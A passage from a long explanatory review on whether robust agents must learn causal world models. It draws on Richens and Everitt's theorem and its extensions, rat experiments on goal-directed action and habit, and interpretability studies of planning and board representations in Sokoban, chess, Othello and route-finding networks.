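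A system with a causal model can also work out what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that assigns probabilities to both the hidden state of the world and the possible changes to it. For example, suppose a working needle reads high before one storm in four, and the householder thinks there is a 10% chance that the needle is stuck at high. One storm after a high reading raises this probability to 31%, and a second raises it to 64%. The paper proves that the value of acting on such beliefs still has the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on. This shows that a causal model is useful when changes are unannounced, but not that every successful system must have one.

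The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* points out that announcements of changes reach the system from outside the causal graph. A person learns about rain through their eyes and ears, which are part of the same world as the rain and can be deceived. The householder in the theorem always receives an accurate description of the change, even when the barometer is covered. The theorem therefore doesn't cover how to decide whether to believe a report that the needle is stuck.

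### How many changes the system must handle

Richens and Everitt illustrate their result with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects, and the doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out what has changed. To assess the patients' risks correctly, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and symptoms affect each other.

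The theorem requires the system to cope with far more than one new ward. A variable with ten possible values has 10¹⁰ local interventions, because each value can be mapped to any of the ten. Ten such variables have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of these interventions, not counting mixtures of them. The proof needs far fewer, but for each variable it still sets the other nine to each of their billion possible combinations of values. Many of these changes would never happen in practice.

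A system that faces only a few kinds of change can manage with less knowledge. Suppose the only change is that a child sometimes jams the needle, and someone always tells the householder. The householder can then follow the needle when it works and leave the umbrella at home when it doesn't. To do this, the householder must know that a jammed needle doesn't affect the weather and that dry days are more common than storms, but needn't know that air pressure exists. Richens and Everitt expect that systems which cope with fewer changes still reveal some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

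The Alignment Forum post raises a smaller problem with the set of changes. Richens and Everitt treat hiding the needle from the system as a local intervention. But jamming the needle affects everything that depends on its normal movements, whereas covering the dial hides those movements only from the householder. The theorem therefore needs a kind of change that its definition of local interventions doesn't include.

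### Decisions that change the environment

Richens and Everitt assume that every decision they consider influences the utility directly and not through any other variable. For example, taking an umbrella has no effect on the weather. This assumption fits most classification and prediction problems, but it excludes most robots, whose actions matter because of what they do to the environment. They expected that someone could remove the assumption.

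*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version that allows decisions to affect the environment. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) illustrates such a decision with a controller that turns a lawn sprinkler on or off. The controller receives the month as input, and the month affects the chance of rain. Rain and the sprinkler both affect how wet the lawn is, and the utility rewards a wet lawn but penalises wasted water.

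The extension works because the observer can fix every variable except one, which stops the decision from influencing the fixed variables, and then look for a switch point as before. This doesn't work for a variable that the decision affects directly, because that variable has a different probability for each option.

For example, suppose that on a dry day the lawn gets wet with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler is on and 0.4 if it is off. A wet lawn is worth 1 and the water costs 0.2. The observer announces that someone will force the lawn to be wet with probability q, in which case using the sprinkler would only waste water. The best choice switches from on to off when

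(1 − q)(0.9 − 0.4 − 0.2) = 0.2q

which gives q = 0.6. But probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 would give the same switch point, because only the difference between them matters. The controller's choices reveal how much the sprinkler helps, but not how likely the lawn is to be wet in either case.

In the earlier workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan deal with this by assuming that the observer already knows which variables the decision directly affects and with what probabilities. In the sprinkler example, the observer would have to know how rain and the sprinkler wet the lawn, and could then recover how the chance of rain depends on the month. The method therefore assumes, rather than recovers, the system's knowledge of what its own actions do, which is particularly important for a system that acts on the world.

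The difficulty is smaller when the system makes a series of decisions. Ceriscioli and Mohan treat yesterday's action as one more variable in today's environment, which allows the observer to recover the action's delayed effects. The system then has to respond optimally when told that someone interfered with its earlier action. The environment's rules must also stay the same over time, or the results will apply only to the days tested. For example, tests on two days in the rainy season might suggest that irrigation has no effect on a farm's soil, because the soil is already soaked.

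The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment has therefore been removed, but only under other restrictions. Ceriscioli and Mohan's method requires a system that always chooses optimally, and they describe extending it to imperfect systems as work in progress. The number of calculations it needs also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ceriscioli says systems with limited performance still need study, and suggests finding out what they believe about causes, including which parts of their environment they consider safe to manipulate.

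### What a missing causal model implies

The theorem also implies that if a system's policies do not determine the causal graph, and it doesn't retrain, its regret must exceed the limit under at least one local intervention. In its slides on the theorem, Causal Incentives (2024), a research group that includes Everitt, concludes that a system can't generalise to all these changes if it can't learn the causal model from its training data.

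For instance, suppose an engineer trains a network to diagnose a disease from symptoms, using only a large collection of medical records. Like barometer readings, the records alone may fit causal graphs with the arrow in either direction. Without further assumptions, the network therefore can't be reliable under every change to the disease or the symptoms. Data from a changed environment may help determine the arrow's direction, even if the data doesn't include diagnoses. If changing the disease's prevalence also changes how common the symptoms are, the disease influences the symptoms.

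The theorem does not identify the change that will cause the failure or show how likely that change is. A householder who wrongly believed that the needle causes storms would take the umbrella after hearing that a child had jammed the needle low. The average score on such days would be 0.3 instead of 0.7, a regret of 0.4. But if this happened on one day in a thousand, the average loss would be only 0.0004 a day. The mistake might never show up in tests or matter, but it would matter a great deal if every household had the same barometer and a manufacturing fault jammed all the needles at once.

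A single failure does not show that a system lacks a causal model. The system may have a good model but miscalculate the best choice, or it may have misunderstood the announcement. The theorem connects failure under some change to missing information in the policy, so finding the cause of a particular failure requires further evidence about how the system made its choice.

### Transportability and other inductive biases

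Pearl and Elias Bareinboim had already developed a theory in causal inference, called transportability, about when knowledge from one environment can be applied to another. The theory starts from a causal graph, data from the old environment, and partial information about how the new one differs. It determines whether these are enough to calculate a given quantity in the new environment.

Suppose the householder moves to a town where the pressure is low on 90% of days. If the towns differ only in how often the pressure is low, the householder can combine the new frequencies with the old probabilities:

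P(storm in new town) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55

Taking the umbrella is now the better choice, and the householder could work this out before seeing a storm in the new town. The calculation would be wrong if, for example, nearby mountains changed how low pressure leads to storms, so the causal graph has to show that nothing else relevant differs between the towns.

Transportability theory gives the exact conditions under which such calculations are possible, but only when all the assumptions are expressed as a causal graph. Using it to prove that every adaptable system needs causal knowledge would therefore be circular. Richens and Everitt point out that neural networks rely on many other inductive biases, which are features of a learning method that make it prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For instance, engineers can design an image classifier whose answer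 stays the same when an object moves within the picture. The classifier then copes with moved objects without any information about what moved them.

Richens and Everitt accept that inductive biases like this may be enough for low regret in many real tasks, without causal knowledge. Their theorem applies to any system that copes with all local interventions, however it was trained. If some inductive bias produced such a system, the causal graph could still be recovered from its policies, so the bias would have been a way of acquiring causal information.

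The disagreement is therefore mainly about narrower sets of changes. A classifier that copes with moved objects may still fail when the lighting changes, and a designer can add another bias for that. This works when the designer can list the likely changes in advance, but it doesn't protect against a change that nobody thought of. A system with a correct causal model could work out a response to any change that someone described to it in terms of the model's variables.

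### Why new surroundings require more knowledge than new goals

A householder who also uses the barometer to decide when to hang out the washing or water the garden still needs only the probability of a storm for each reading, as long as nobody tampers with the needle. If a child jams the needle, the direction of the causal arrow starts to matter.

Richens and colleagues make the same comparison for systems that act on the world. Suppose a robot can press a button that, with probability 0.9, turns on a lamp and a bell at the same moment. In one building the lamp's circuit sets off the bell, and in another the bell's circuit turns on the lamp. The bell always attracts the neighbour's attention, and the robot can also shout, which attracts it with probability 0.5. The transition function is the same in both buildings, so the same policy is best in both for any goal involving the lamp, the bell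 or the neighbour.

Now someone disables the lamp and tells the robot. In the first building, the bell no longer works, so a robot that needs the neighbour's attention should shout. In the second, the bell still works and the robot should press the button. The robot can't tell which to do from the transition function of the intact building, even if it knows every probability exactly. It needs to know whether the lamp affects the bell or the bell affects the lamp.

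The reverse does not hold. The policies of a system that copes with every local intervention determine the causal model, and by Theorem 3 that model is enough to find the best policy for any other goal involving the same variables. Coping with all these interventions therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing all goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues suggest this may be part of a wider hierarchy, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge.

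The two theorems still differ because the original result about changed surroundings excludes decisions that affect the environment, while the result about many goals depends on such decisions. The comparison also concerns complete sets of changes and goals. A householder who copes only with a jammed needle needs much less causal knowledge than a robot that can reach thousands of goals in a building that never changes.

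## Experiments on animals: goal-directed action and habit

Psychologists also test what a system knows by changing its goals or its surroundings, mostly in experiments on rats. A rat may press a lever because it knows that pressing brings food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. Edward Thorndike, who studied cats escaping from puzzle boxes in the 1890s, thought that animals learn only in the second way. Under his law of effect, a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, and the animal learns nothing about what the response leads to. Edward Tolman argued in 1932 that animals expect particular outcomes. As long as nothing changes, both accounts predict that the rat will press.

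Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed two criteria for goal-directed action. According to Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, an action is goal-directed if it depends on the present value of its outcome and on the contingency between the action and the outcome. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* states the contingency criterion more strongly, as knowledge of what the action causes. On this definition, goal-directed action requires causal knowledge, and the experiments are meant to detect that knowledge. Psychologists usually call a learned action that does not meet these criteria a habit.

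### Making the food unpleasant

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, the rats earned 50 rewards for single presses and then 50 more at an average of nine presses each. Adams and Dickinson then used illness to give one group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. When they let the rats press the lever again without delivering any food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

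Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had come to dislike a food. The rats also couldn't have discovered during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, because pressing produced nothing. They must have learned separately that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad, then combined the two. They are unlikely to have had a stored response for this situation, since they had never experienced the earned food going bad before.

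In a later experiment by Colwill and Rescorla (1985), which Blaisdell describes, rats could press a lever or pull a chain. One action earned sugar water and the other earned pellets. After the experimenters paired one food with illness, the rats mainly cut down on the action that had earned that food, so they had learned which action led to which food.

A rat can know that an action leads to an outcome and still keep performing the action after the outcome has been devalued. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. They made eight of the rats ill immediately after a session with sugar water and the other eight six hours later, too late for the rats to connect the illness with the drink.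 In a test without sugar water the next day, the rats made ill immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after the illness also performed the first action less often. The rats apparently had to taste the sugar water again to learn that they now disliked it.

### Making the action useless

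Contingency degradation tests the other criterion. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a version that divides each session into seconds. The first press in any second has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a pellet, and a second without a press has the same chance. In Pearl's notation,

P(pellet | do(press)) = P(pellet | do(no press)) = 0.05

so the rat gets three pellets a minute on average whatever it does. Rats generally press less under such conditions. When Colwill and Rescorla gave rats one of two foods for free, Blaisdell reports, the rats reduced the action that earned that food and kept up the other.

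This test is less demanding than devaluation in one respect. The food keeps arriving, so a rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now brings no more food than waiting. Trial and error less easily explains why rats reduce only one action, because free food makes waiting more attractive compared with both. But free sugar water also reduces a rat's appetite for sugar water, so devaluation may cause part of the drop.

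An animal can also meet one of the two criteria without meeting the other. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* cites an experiment by Balleine and Dickinson in which rats with damage to the insular cortex no longer responded to devaluation but still responded to contingency degradation. An experimenter who ran only one of these tests would have misjudged the effect of the damage.

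### Does the rat know that pressing causes the food?

A rat that had only learned that pressing and food go together would also press less once the food became unpleasant. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object to treating sensitivity to devaluation as proof of causal knowledge, because this assumes that the rat understands its press as an intervention. In an ordinary lever box, the rat should act the same way whether or not it understands this, because pressing is both correlated with food and a cause of it.

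To test whether an animal distinguishes causes from correlations, an experimenter needs something like the barometer, which is correlated with storms but does not cause them. In *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006), Blaisdell, Sawa, Leising and Waldmann taught rats that a light was followed sometimes by a tone and sometimes by sugar water. The light corresponds to the air pressure, the tone to the needle and the sugar water to the storm. Rats that later heard the tone went to look for sugar water. Rats that produced the tone by pressing a new lever looked less often, as they should if they understood that the lever, rather than the light, had caused the tone. Dwyer, Starns and Honey replied in 2009 that pressing the lever may have interfered with visiting the feeder. The evidence that rats distinguish causes from correlations is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they know which food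 an action leads to.

### From action to habit

Adams (1982) let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing a lever and others 500, then gave half of each group an aversion to the food. Nelson reports that in a test without food, the aversion reduced pressing only among the rats that had earned 100 rewards. When pressing earned food again, all the rats with an aversion pressed less, so the extra training had not prevented the aversion.

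Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith (1998) found that more training also made rats less sensitive to a change in contingency. Their rats first earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each of two levers. The experimenters then added free sugar water, which was delayed if the rat pressed one of the levers, though both levers still produced pellets. Rats with less training learned to avoid the lever that delayed the sugar water, while those with more training kept pressing it.

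Whether an action becomes habitual depends on the schedule of rewards as well as their number. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so pressing faster earns more. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after a certain time, so extra presses earn little. Nelson describes an experiment in which rats trained on interval schedules ignored devaluation after only brief training, whereas rats trained on ratio schedules responded to it. The interval-trained rats may have ignored devaluation because rats on such schedules rarely notice any connection between how much they press and how much they eat.

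Having a choice can also keep an action goal-directed. In *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) taught 42 children aged three and four to touch pictures of two butterflies on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon series. Half the children saw both butterflies at once, and the rest saw them one at a time. The experimenters then showed clips from one series over and over. When both butterflies reappeared but no longer played clips, the children who had trained with both at once preferred the butterfly for the other series. Those who had trained with one at a time showed no such preference.

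An animal acting from habit may still know what its action leads to. Nelson cites a study by Coutureau and Killcross in which devaluation no longer affected rats' pressing after long training. When the experimenters temporarily inactivated a brain region called the infralimbic cortex, devaluation affected the rats' pressing again. The rats must have kept their knowledge of what pressing led to, even when it wasn't guiding them.

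### How well does the effect of training replicate?

Several laboratories have produced habits in rats by training them for a long time on a single action, but others have failed to produce habits under different conditions. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes an experiment in which rats could earn food only while a tone was playing. Devaluation reduced their pressing after 4, 22 and even 66 sessions. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Garr and Delamater trained rats on a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days. Both groups were equally goal-directed overall, although devaluation affected the timing of actions differently in the two groups.

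The evidence for habits is weaker in people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported in 2009 that after three days of training, people kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day of training pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits, including attempts to replicate this result. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure with contingency degradation. However, *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that extra practice made people more prone to slips in a computer maze.

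Some apparent habits may be ordinary goal-directed actions. In earlier experiments, many people kept pressing for the devalued snack after only one day of training, which some researchers took as a sign that habits form quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They tested 107 students in a version where the devalued outcome cost money. The amount of training again made no difference, but this time most people adjusted their responses. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the change. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed data from two earlier studies and found more habit-like behaviour where devaluation had been less effective.

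Experimenters infer a habit when behaviour does not change after the outcome is devalued, but behaviour may also stay the same because the devaluation was ineffective. The failures to produce habits through extended practice cast doubt on the rule that enough practice turns any action into a habit. They do not undermine Adams and Dickinson's original finding, since the animals and people in these studies mostly continued to respond to the value of the outcome.

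### Model-based and model-free control

Reinforcement-learning theory explains the difference between the two kinds of action by how the animal calculates the value of pressing. A model-free learner updates its score for pressing after each attempt:

new score = old score + α × (reward − old score)

where α sets the speed of learning. If every press brings food worth 1, the score approaches 1. Illness away from the lever doesn't change it, because the rat isn't pressing, so the rat presses as before when it returns. A model-based learner instead calculates

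value of pressing = Σ P(outcome | press) × present value of outcome

If the food's value falls from 1 to −1, the value of pressing falls with it, before the rat has pressed again.

The theory can also explain why training matters. An animal can learn a useful model from a few experiences, but calculating with it takes effort and can introduce errors. Scores take more experience to become reliable. An animal that relies on whichever method is less uncertain would therefore start with the model and later switch to the scores.

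Habits are only approximately equivalent to model-free control. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* criticises the confusion over what the two terms imply. For example, some researchers describe model-free control as a link between stimulus and response, although a model-free learner also stores how much reward to expect. Thorndike's stimulus-response link includes no such expectation.

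Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011 to distinguish the two methods in people without needing long training or devaluation. For example, a player might choose between a red and a blue button. Red leads to room X 70% of the time and to room Y otherwise, and blue does the reverse. In each room, the player makes another choice, which may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

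The informative trials are those with an unusual transition. Suppose the player presses red, ends up in Y and wins. A simple model-free learner raises its score for red and tends to press red again. A model-based learner raises its estimate for Y, which blue reaches more often. If it now expects to win with probability 0.4 in X and 0.7 in Y, it calculates

red: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49

blue: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61

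and switches to blue. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices were a mixture of the two patterns.

However, a player could follow the rule "after winning in Y, press blue" without calculating anything. Akam, Costa and Dayan pointed out in 2015 that a player with enough practice could learn such rules through model-free learning, and networks trained without a model can learn to behave this way too. The task is therefore better evidence of planning in a new player than in an experienced one.

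### Passing the tests without a full model

An animal could respond to devaluation by keeping a separate score for each kind of reward. *Reward Bases* proposes that the animal does this and weights each score by how much it currently wants that reward. A rat that no longer wanted pellets would give the pellet score a weight of zero and stop pressing the lever, even though it had learned every score by trial and error.

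The successor representation is more like a model. It stores how often the animal can expect to visit each place in the future, starting from where it is now and following its usual policy. In the notation of *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*,

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ × I(sₜ = s′) ], starting from s

Here I is 1 when the animal is in place s′ at time t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later visits. The value of a place s is the sum, over all places s′, of M(s, s′) times the reward at s′. An animal can learn M through trial-and-error updates much like those a model-free learner uses for its scores.

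Suppose a rat can enter a maze by a left or a right door. The left door opens into a corridor that leads to cheese worth 5, and the right door into one that leads to grain worth 3. The food is two steps away on both routes, so with γ = 0.9, M is 0.9² = 0.81 for each. The left door is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 and the right door 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. If illness reduces the value of the cheese to zero, the left door's value falls to zero and the rat goes right. It passes the devaluation test without storing where each single step leads.

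Now suppose the cheese is still good, but the experimenter switches the far ends of the corridors. The rat learns of the switch by starting in the corridors, without going through the doors. It updates the entries for the corridors, but the entries for the doors still reflect the old layout, so it goes left and finds grain. A rat with a full model would combine "the left door opens into the left corridor" with "the left corridor now leads to grain" and go right. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments by Momennejad and colleagues in which people had the same kind of difficulty when transitions changed.

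The successor representation's predictions also depend on the policy the animal has been following, so they can mislead when a new goal calls for a different route, as *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* points out. A transition function doesn't have this limitation, but lever-box experiments can't show the difference, because food follows a press almost at once and there is no route to recalculate.

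### Is a reliable habit goal-directed?

By Dickinson and Balleine's criteria, a rat that presses a lever from habit is not acting in a goal-directed way, even if pressing gets it food every day. *GOALIATH* argues that requiring an animal to have beliefs about an outcome and a desire for it adds unnecessary theory to the concept of a goal. The habit is goal-directed in a weaker sense, because it produces food and exists only because pressing produced food in the past.

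Adams's rats with long training fit this weaker sense. They ignored the devaluation while no food came, but pressed less once the unpleasant food arrived. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. The rats would also meet this definition, as long as the test gave them time to learn. Without further learning, the habit is like a frozen policy. Even the learning can be slow, as it was in the rats that went on delaying their own sugar water.

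If goal-directed action requires causal knowledge by definition, no experiment could find a goal-directed action without it. The experiments do show that rats learn what their actions lead to even when the task doesn't require it, since a rat that followed the law of effect would earn the same food. This knowledge becomes useful when something changes. Devaluation changes the goal, and rats can respond to it without further practice. Contingency degradation changes the surroundings, but rats usually learn about it by continuing to press, which is a form of retraining that the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem exclude. The maze with the switched corridors comes closer to those conditions, but even people often fail to adapt on tests of that kind.

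## Experiments on machines built or trained without a world model

Engineers know which parts they gave a machine, and they can read and change every number inside a trained network. They can therefore check whether a machine has a world model that nobody gave it, whereas psychologists have to infer what a rat knows from its behaviour.

### Robots that kept looking

In the early 1980s, a mobile robot usually built a model of its surroundings, planned a path through the model and then moved. The American defence research agency DARPA paid for a vehicle that was meant to use this method to follow a paved road in daylight. Its first versions built three-dimensional models of the road from camera images that were often absurdly wrong. Two teams then got vehicles to drive successfully without such a model, using programs that found the road in each image and steered to stay on it.

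In 1991, Brooks generalised this lesson by claiming that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps looking at its surroundings has less need to remember or predict them. In Brooks's laboratory at MIT, Jonathan Connell built Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices, picked up soda cans and carried them back to where it had started. Herbert stored nothing for longer than three seconds, and its behaviour modules did not send each other messages. One module drove the robot until a can was in front of its arm. The arm began to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in Herbert's hand, the arm would therefore retract as if Herbert had found the can itself.

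Herbert got home by following rules such as "when going south through a door, turn left". It used one set of rules when its fingers were apart and another when they were closed around a can. It did not plan paths or build maps, although observers thought it was doing both.

Connell, not the robot, had the causal knowledge behind these rules. He had to know which turns would lead back to the start, and that the wheels would normally stop when a can was within reach. Stopped wheels indicated a can without causing it to be there, as a low barometer reading does with a storm. If someone had held the wheels still, the arm would presumably have started reaching even with no can there.

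Herbert had one job, but the laboratory added a map when a robot had to find its way to different places. Maja Matarić's robot Toto recorded landmarks as it followed walls, and linked the ones that were next to each other. When Toto was sent to a landmark, a signal spread from that landmark through the links to the robot's current position and indicated which way to go. Brooks accepted that Toto made predictions and plans. He objected to central, symbolic models that a separate reasoning program consults, but not to every representation of the world. He also said that nobody could yet tell whether his approach would work for arbitrarily complex systems. His robots could learn maps and how to coordinate their legs, but an attempt to make them learn entirely new behaviours had failed.

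### A plan inside a Sokoban player

Brooks's team designed their robots' behaviour by hand, but nobody chooses the rules a trained network follows, so researchers have to examine its internals to find out what it learned.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that learns the game by model-free learning. It plays better if it has to stand still for a few steps first. This may be because it uses the extra steps to plan, but a complicated set of reflexes might also benefit from more processing.

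In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan inside such a network. Their network had three layers, each with a memory that was laid out like the board and held 32 numbers for every square. It updated this memory three times before each move. For each square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, if ever, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it, if ever.

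To decode the answers, they trained simple programs called linear probes. For each possible answer, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, then chooses the answer with the highest sum. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself. With only 160 weights, a probe is too simple to solve the puzzle, so the network must have been storing information about its own future moves and their effects on the boxes.

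Bush and colleagues drew the decoded answers as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network started with a short route that a wall or another box made impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the decoded plans predicted its later moves better.

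The researchers then edited the plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route to a solution, where the player normally took the short one. They added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the memory of each square on the short route, and the pattern for stepping onto a square to the memory of the first square on the long route. In other levels, they did the same for the route of a box. The table shows how often the player then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar strength instead.

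| Layer edited | Player's route: decoded pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: decoded pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns probably worked as often as they did because almost any disturbance along the short route could turn the player away from it. The decoded patterns worked much more often, so the network uses the decoded information to choose its moves. A few edits here changed a whole series of moves, unlike a change to one row of a long card, and the player still solved the puzzle.

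The edits alone don't prove that the network compares consequences, because the researchers repeated the "never" pattern at every step and the pattern might simply have blocked one move after another. The main evidence that it does compare them comes from examples in which the network abandoned a bad route before taking it. Bush and colleagues also saved copies of the network during training and found that extra time reliably helped only once the probes could decode its plans well. Together, these findings make planning a much better explanation than reflexes.

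The plan predicts the player's moves and their effects on the boxes, but not what every possible move would do, so it is not a complete transition function. It resembles the successor representation, whose predictions also depend on the animal's own policy, but the Sokoban network can revise its predictions before it moves. In some examples it changed its plan when walls appeared or disappeared, although walls never changed in training.

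The network's memory has the same layout as the board, which may have made the plan easier for the network to learn and for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a network of a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in any environment.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network can also play without the search, choosing a move after processing the board position once. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the network on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. A probe could decode the player's next move after the opponent's reply from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

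To find out whether the network used this information, Jenner and colleagues ran it on a slightly altered position and copied the resulting activity into its run on the original position, one square at a time. Changing the activity on the square where the later move would land could sharply reduce the probability of the correct first move, for example from 50% to 13%. For almost all other squares, the effect was much smaller. The network therefore chose its first move partly on the basis of a later one, at least in difficult puzzles. The researchers do not claim that it does this in every position.

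The network's training did involve a world model, however. Leela's search uses the rules of chess to work out where moves lead, and engineers trained the network to predict which moves the search would examine most. The network may have learned to look ahead by imitating a planner, whereas the Sokoban network had no planner to imitate.

Later work found that the network sometimes computes the right move but outputs a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activity at each layer into a choice of move, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. The later moves of the correct solution could still be decoded, and disturbing them still had an effect. Most of the correct solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the last layers generally replaced them with quieter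 moves. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activity to weaken this bias toward safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The result resembles the one in overtrained rats, whose knowledge of what pressing led to reappeared when experimenters inactivated part of their brains.

### A board that the network never saw

In the board game Othello, players place tiles on a grid and turn over their opponent's tiles. In a 2023 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. They didn't show it a board or give it the rules, but its predictions were almost always legal, and probes could decode the state of each square from its activity. When the researchers edited the activity so that the probe indicated a different board, the predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on that board. The network had built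 a representation of the board, although it was trained only to predict moves, and was using that representation to make its predictions.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simple probe decoded the board better when it was trained to distinguish the current player's tiles from the opponent's than when it was trained to distinguish black from white. An experimenter who probes for the wrong variables may therefore miss a world model that the system has.

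Predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

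They therefore used two stricter tests. If two series of moves lead to the same position, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should distinguish the continuations that are legal after one series but not the other. An Othello network trained on artificial games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly, although the two had scored about equally on the older tests. When the experimenters replaced some of the moves with other legal ones, the first network still played almost perfectly and the second soon failed.

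Vafa and other colleagues later trained Othello networks a little further to output the board. The networks' boards often contained mistakes, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had apparently learned only the differences between boards that mattered for their original training task.

Some researchers describe such networks as collections of local rules, or "bags of heuristics". One rule might be that if a player has just placed a tile in a corner and the opponent has the next square, the opponent's tile probably turns over. Many such rules together can produce an accurate representation of the board in familiar games, with errors in cases the rules don't cover. This account is compatible with Li and colleagues' edits, which show that the network uses a representation of the board. The local rules could be how the network computes that representation.

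### Good directions from an incoherent map

The clearest evidence of fragmentary knowledge comes from a network that gave directions around Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them as lists of turns, such as "north, east, east". Without giving either network a map, they trained one on the shortest routes and another on random routes that ended at the destination.

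The first network found the shortest route in 97% of new cases. A probe could decode its current intersection 91% of the time. But when two routes to the same destination reached the same intersection, the network often allowed different turns from there depending on the route taken. It scored 0.10 on this test, where a perfect map would score 1.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the networks' directions. Even the directions from the network trained on random wanderings required streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors could not explain this, because a map drawn from correct directions with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

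They then replaced some of the networks' turns, sending the imaginary driver down another street. The table shows how often the directions still led to the destination along real streets.

| Network trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

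The training routes for the first network averaged about 40 steps. If each of 40 steps has a 1% chance of a detour, the chance of at least one detour is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The network's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, so it apparently failed on most routes with even a single detour.

The other network coped well, although its map was also incoherent. It scored only 0.50 on the test with two routes to the same intersection. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always make a system fragile. Random wanderings contain many wrong turns, so this network's training included recovering from them, whereas the first network was trained only on drivers taking the best route.

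The detours also left the streets unchanged, so someone with a perfect map could handle a detour by finding a route from the new position. A harder test would be to close a bridge and tell the network, which would then have to work out which of its usual routes no longer existed. Such a closure would be closer to the changes in Richens and Everitt's theorem, which links success under those changes to causal knowledge.

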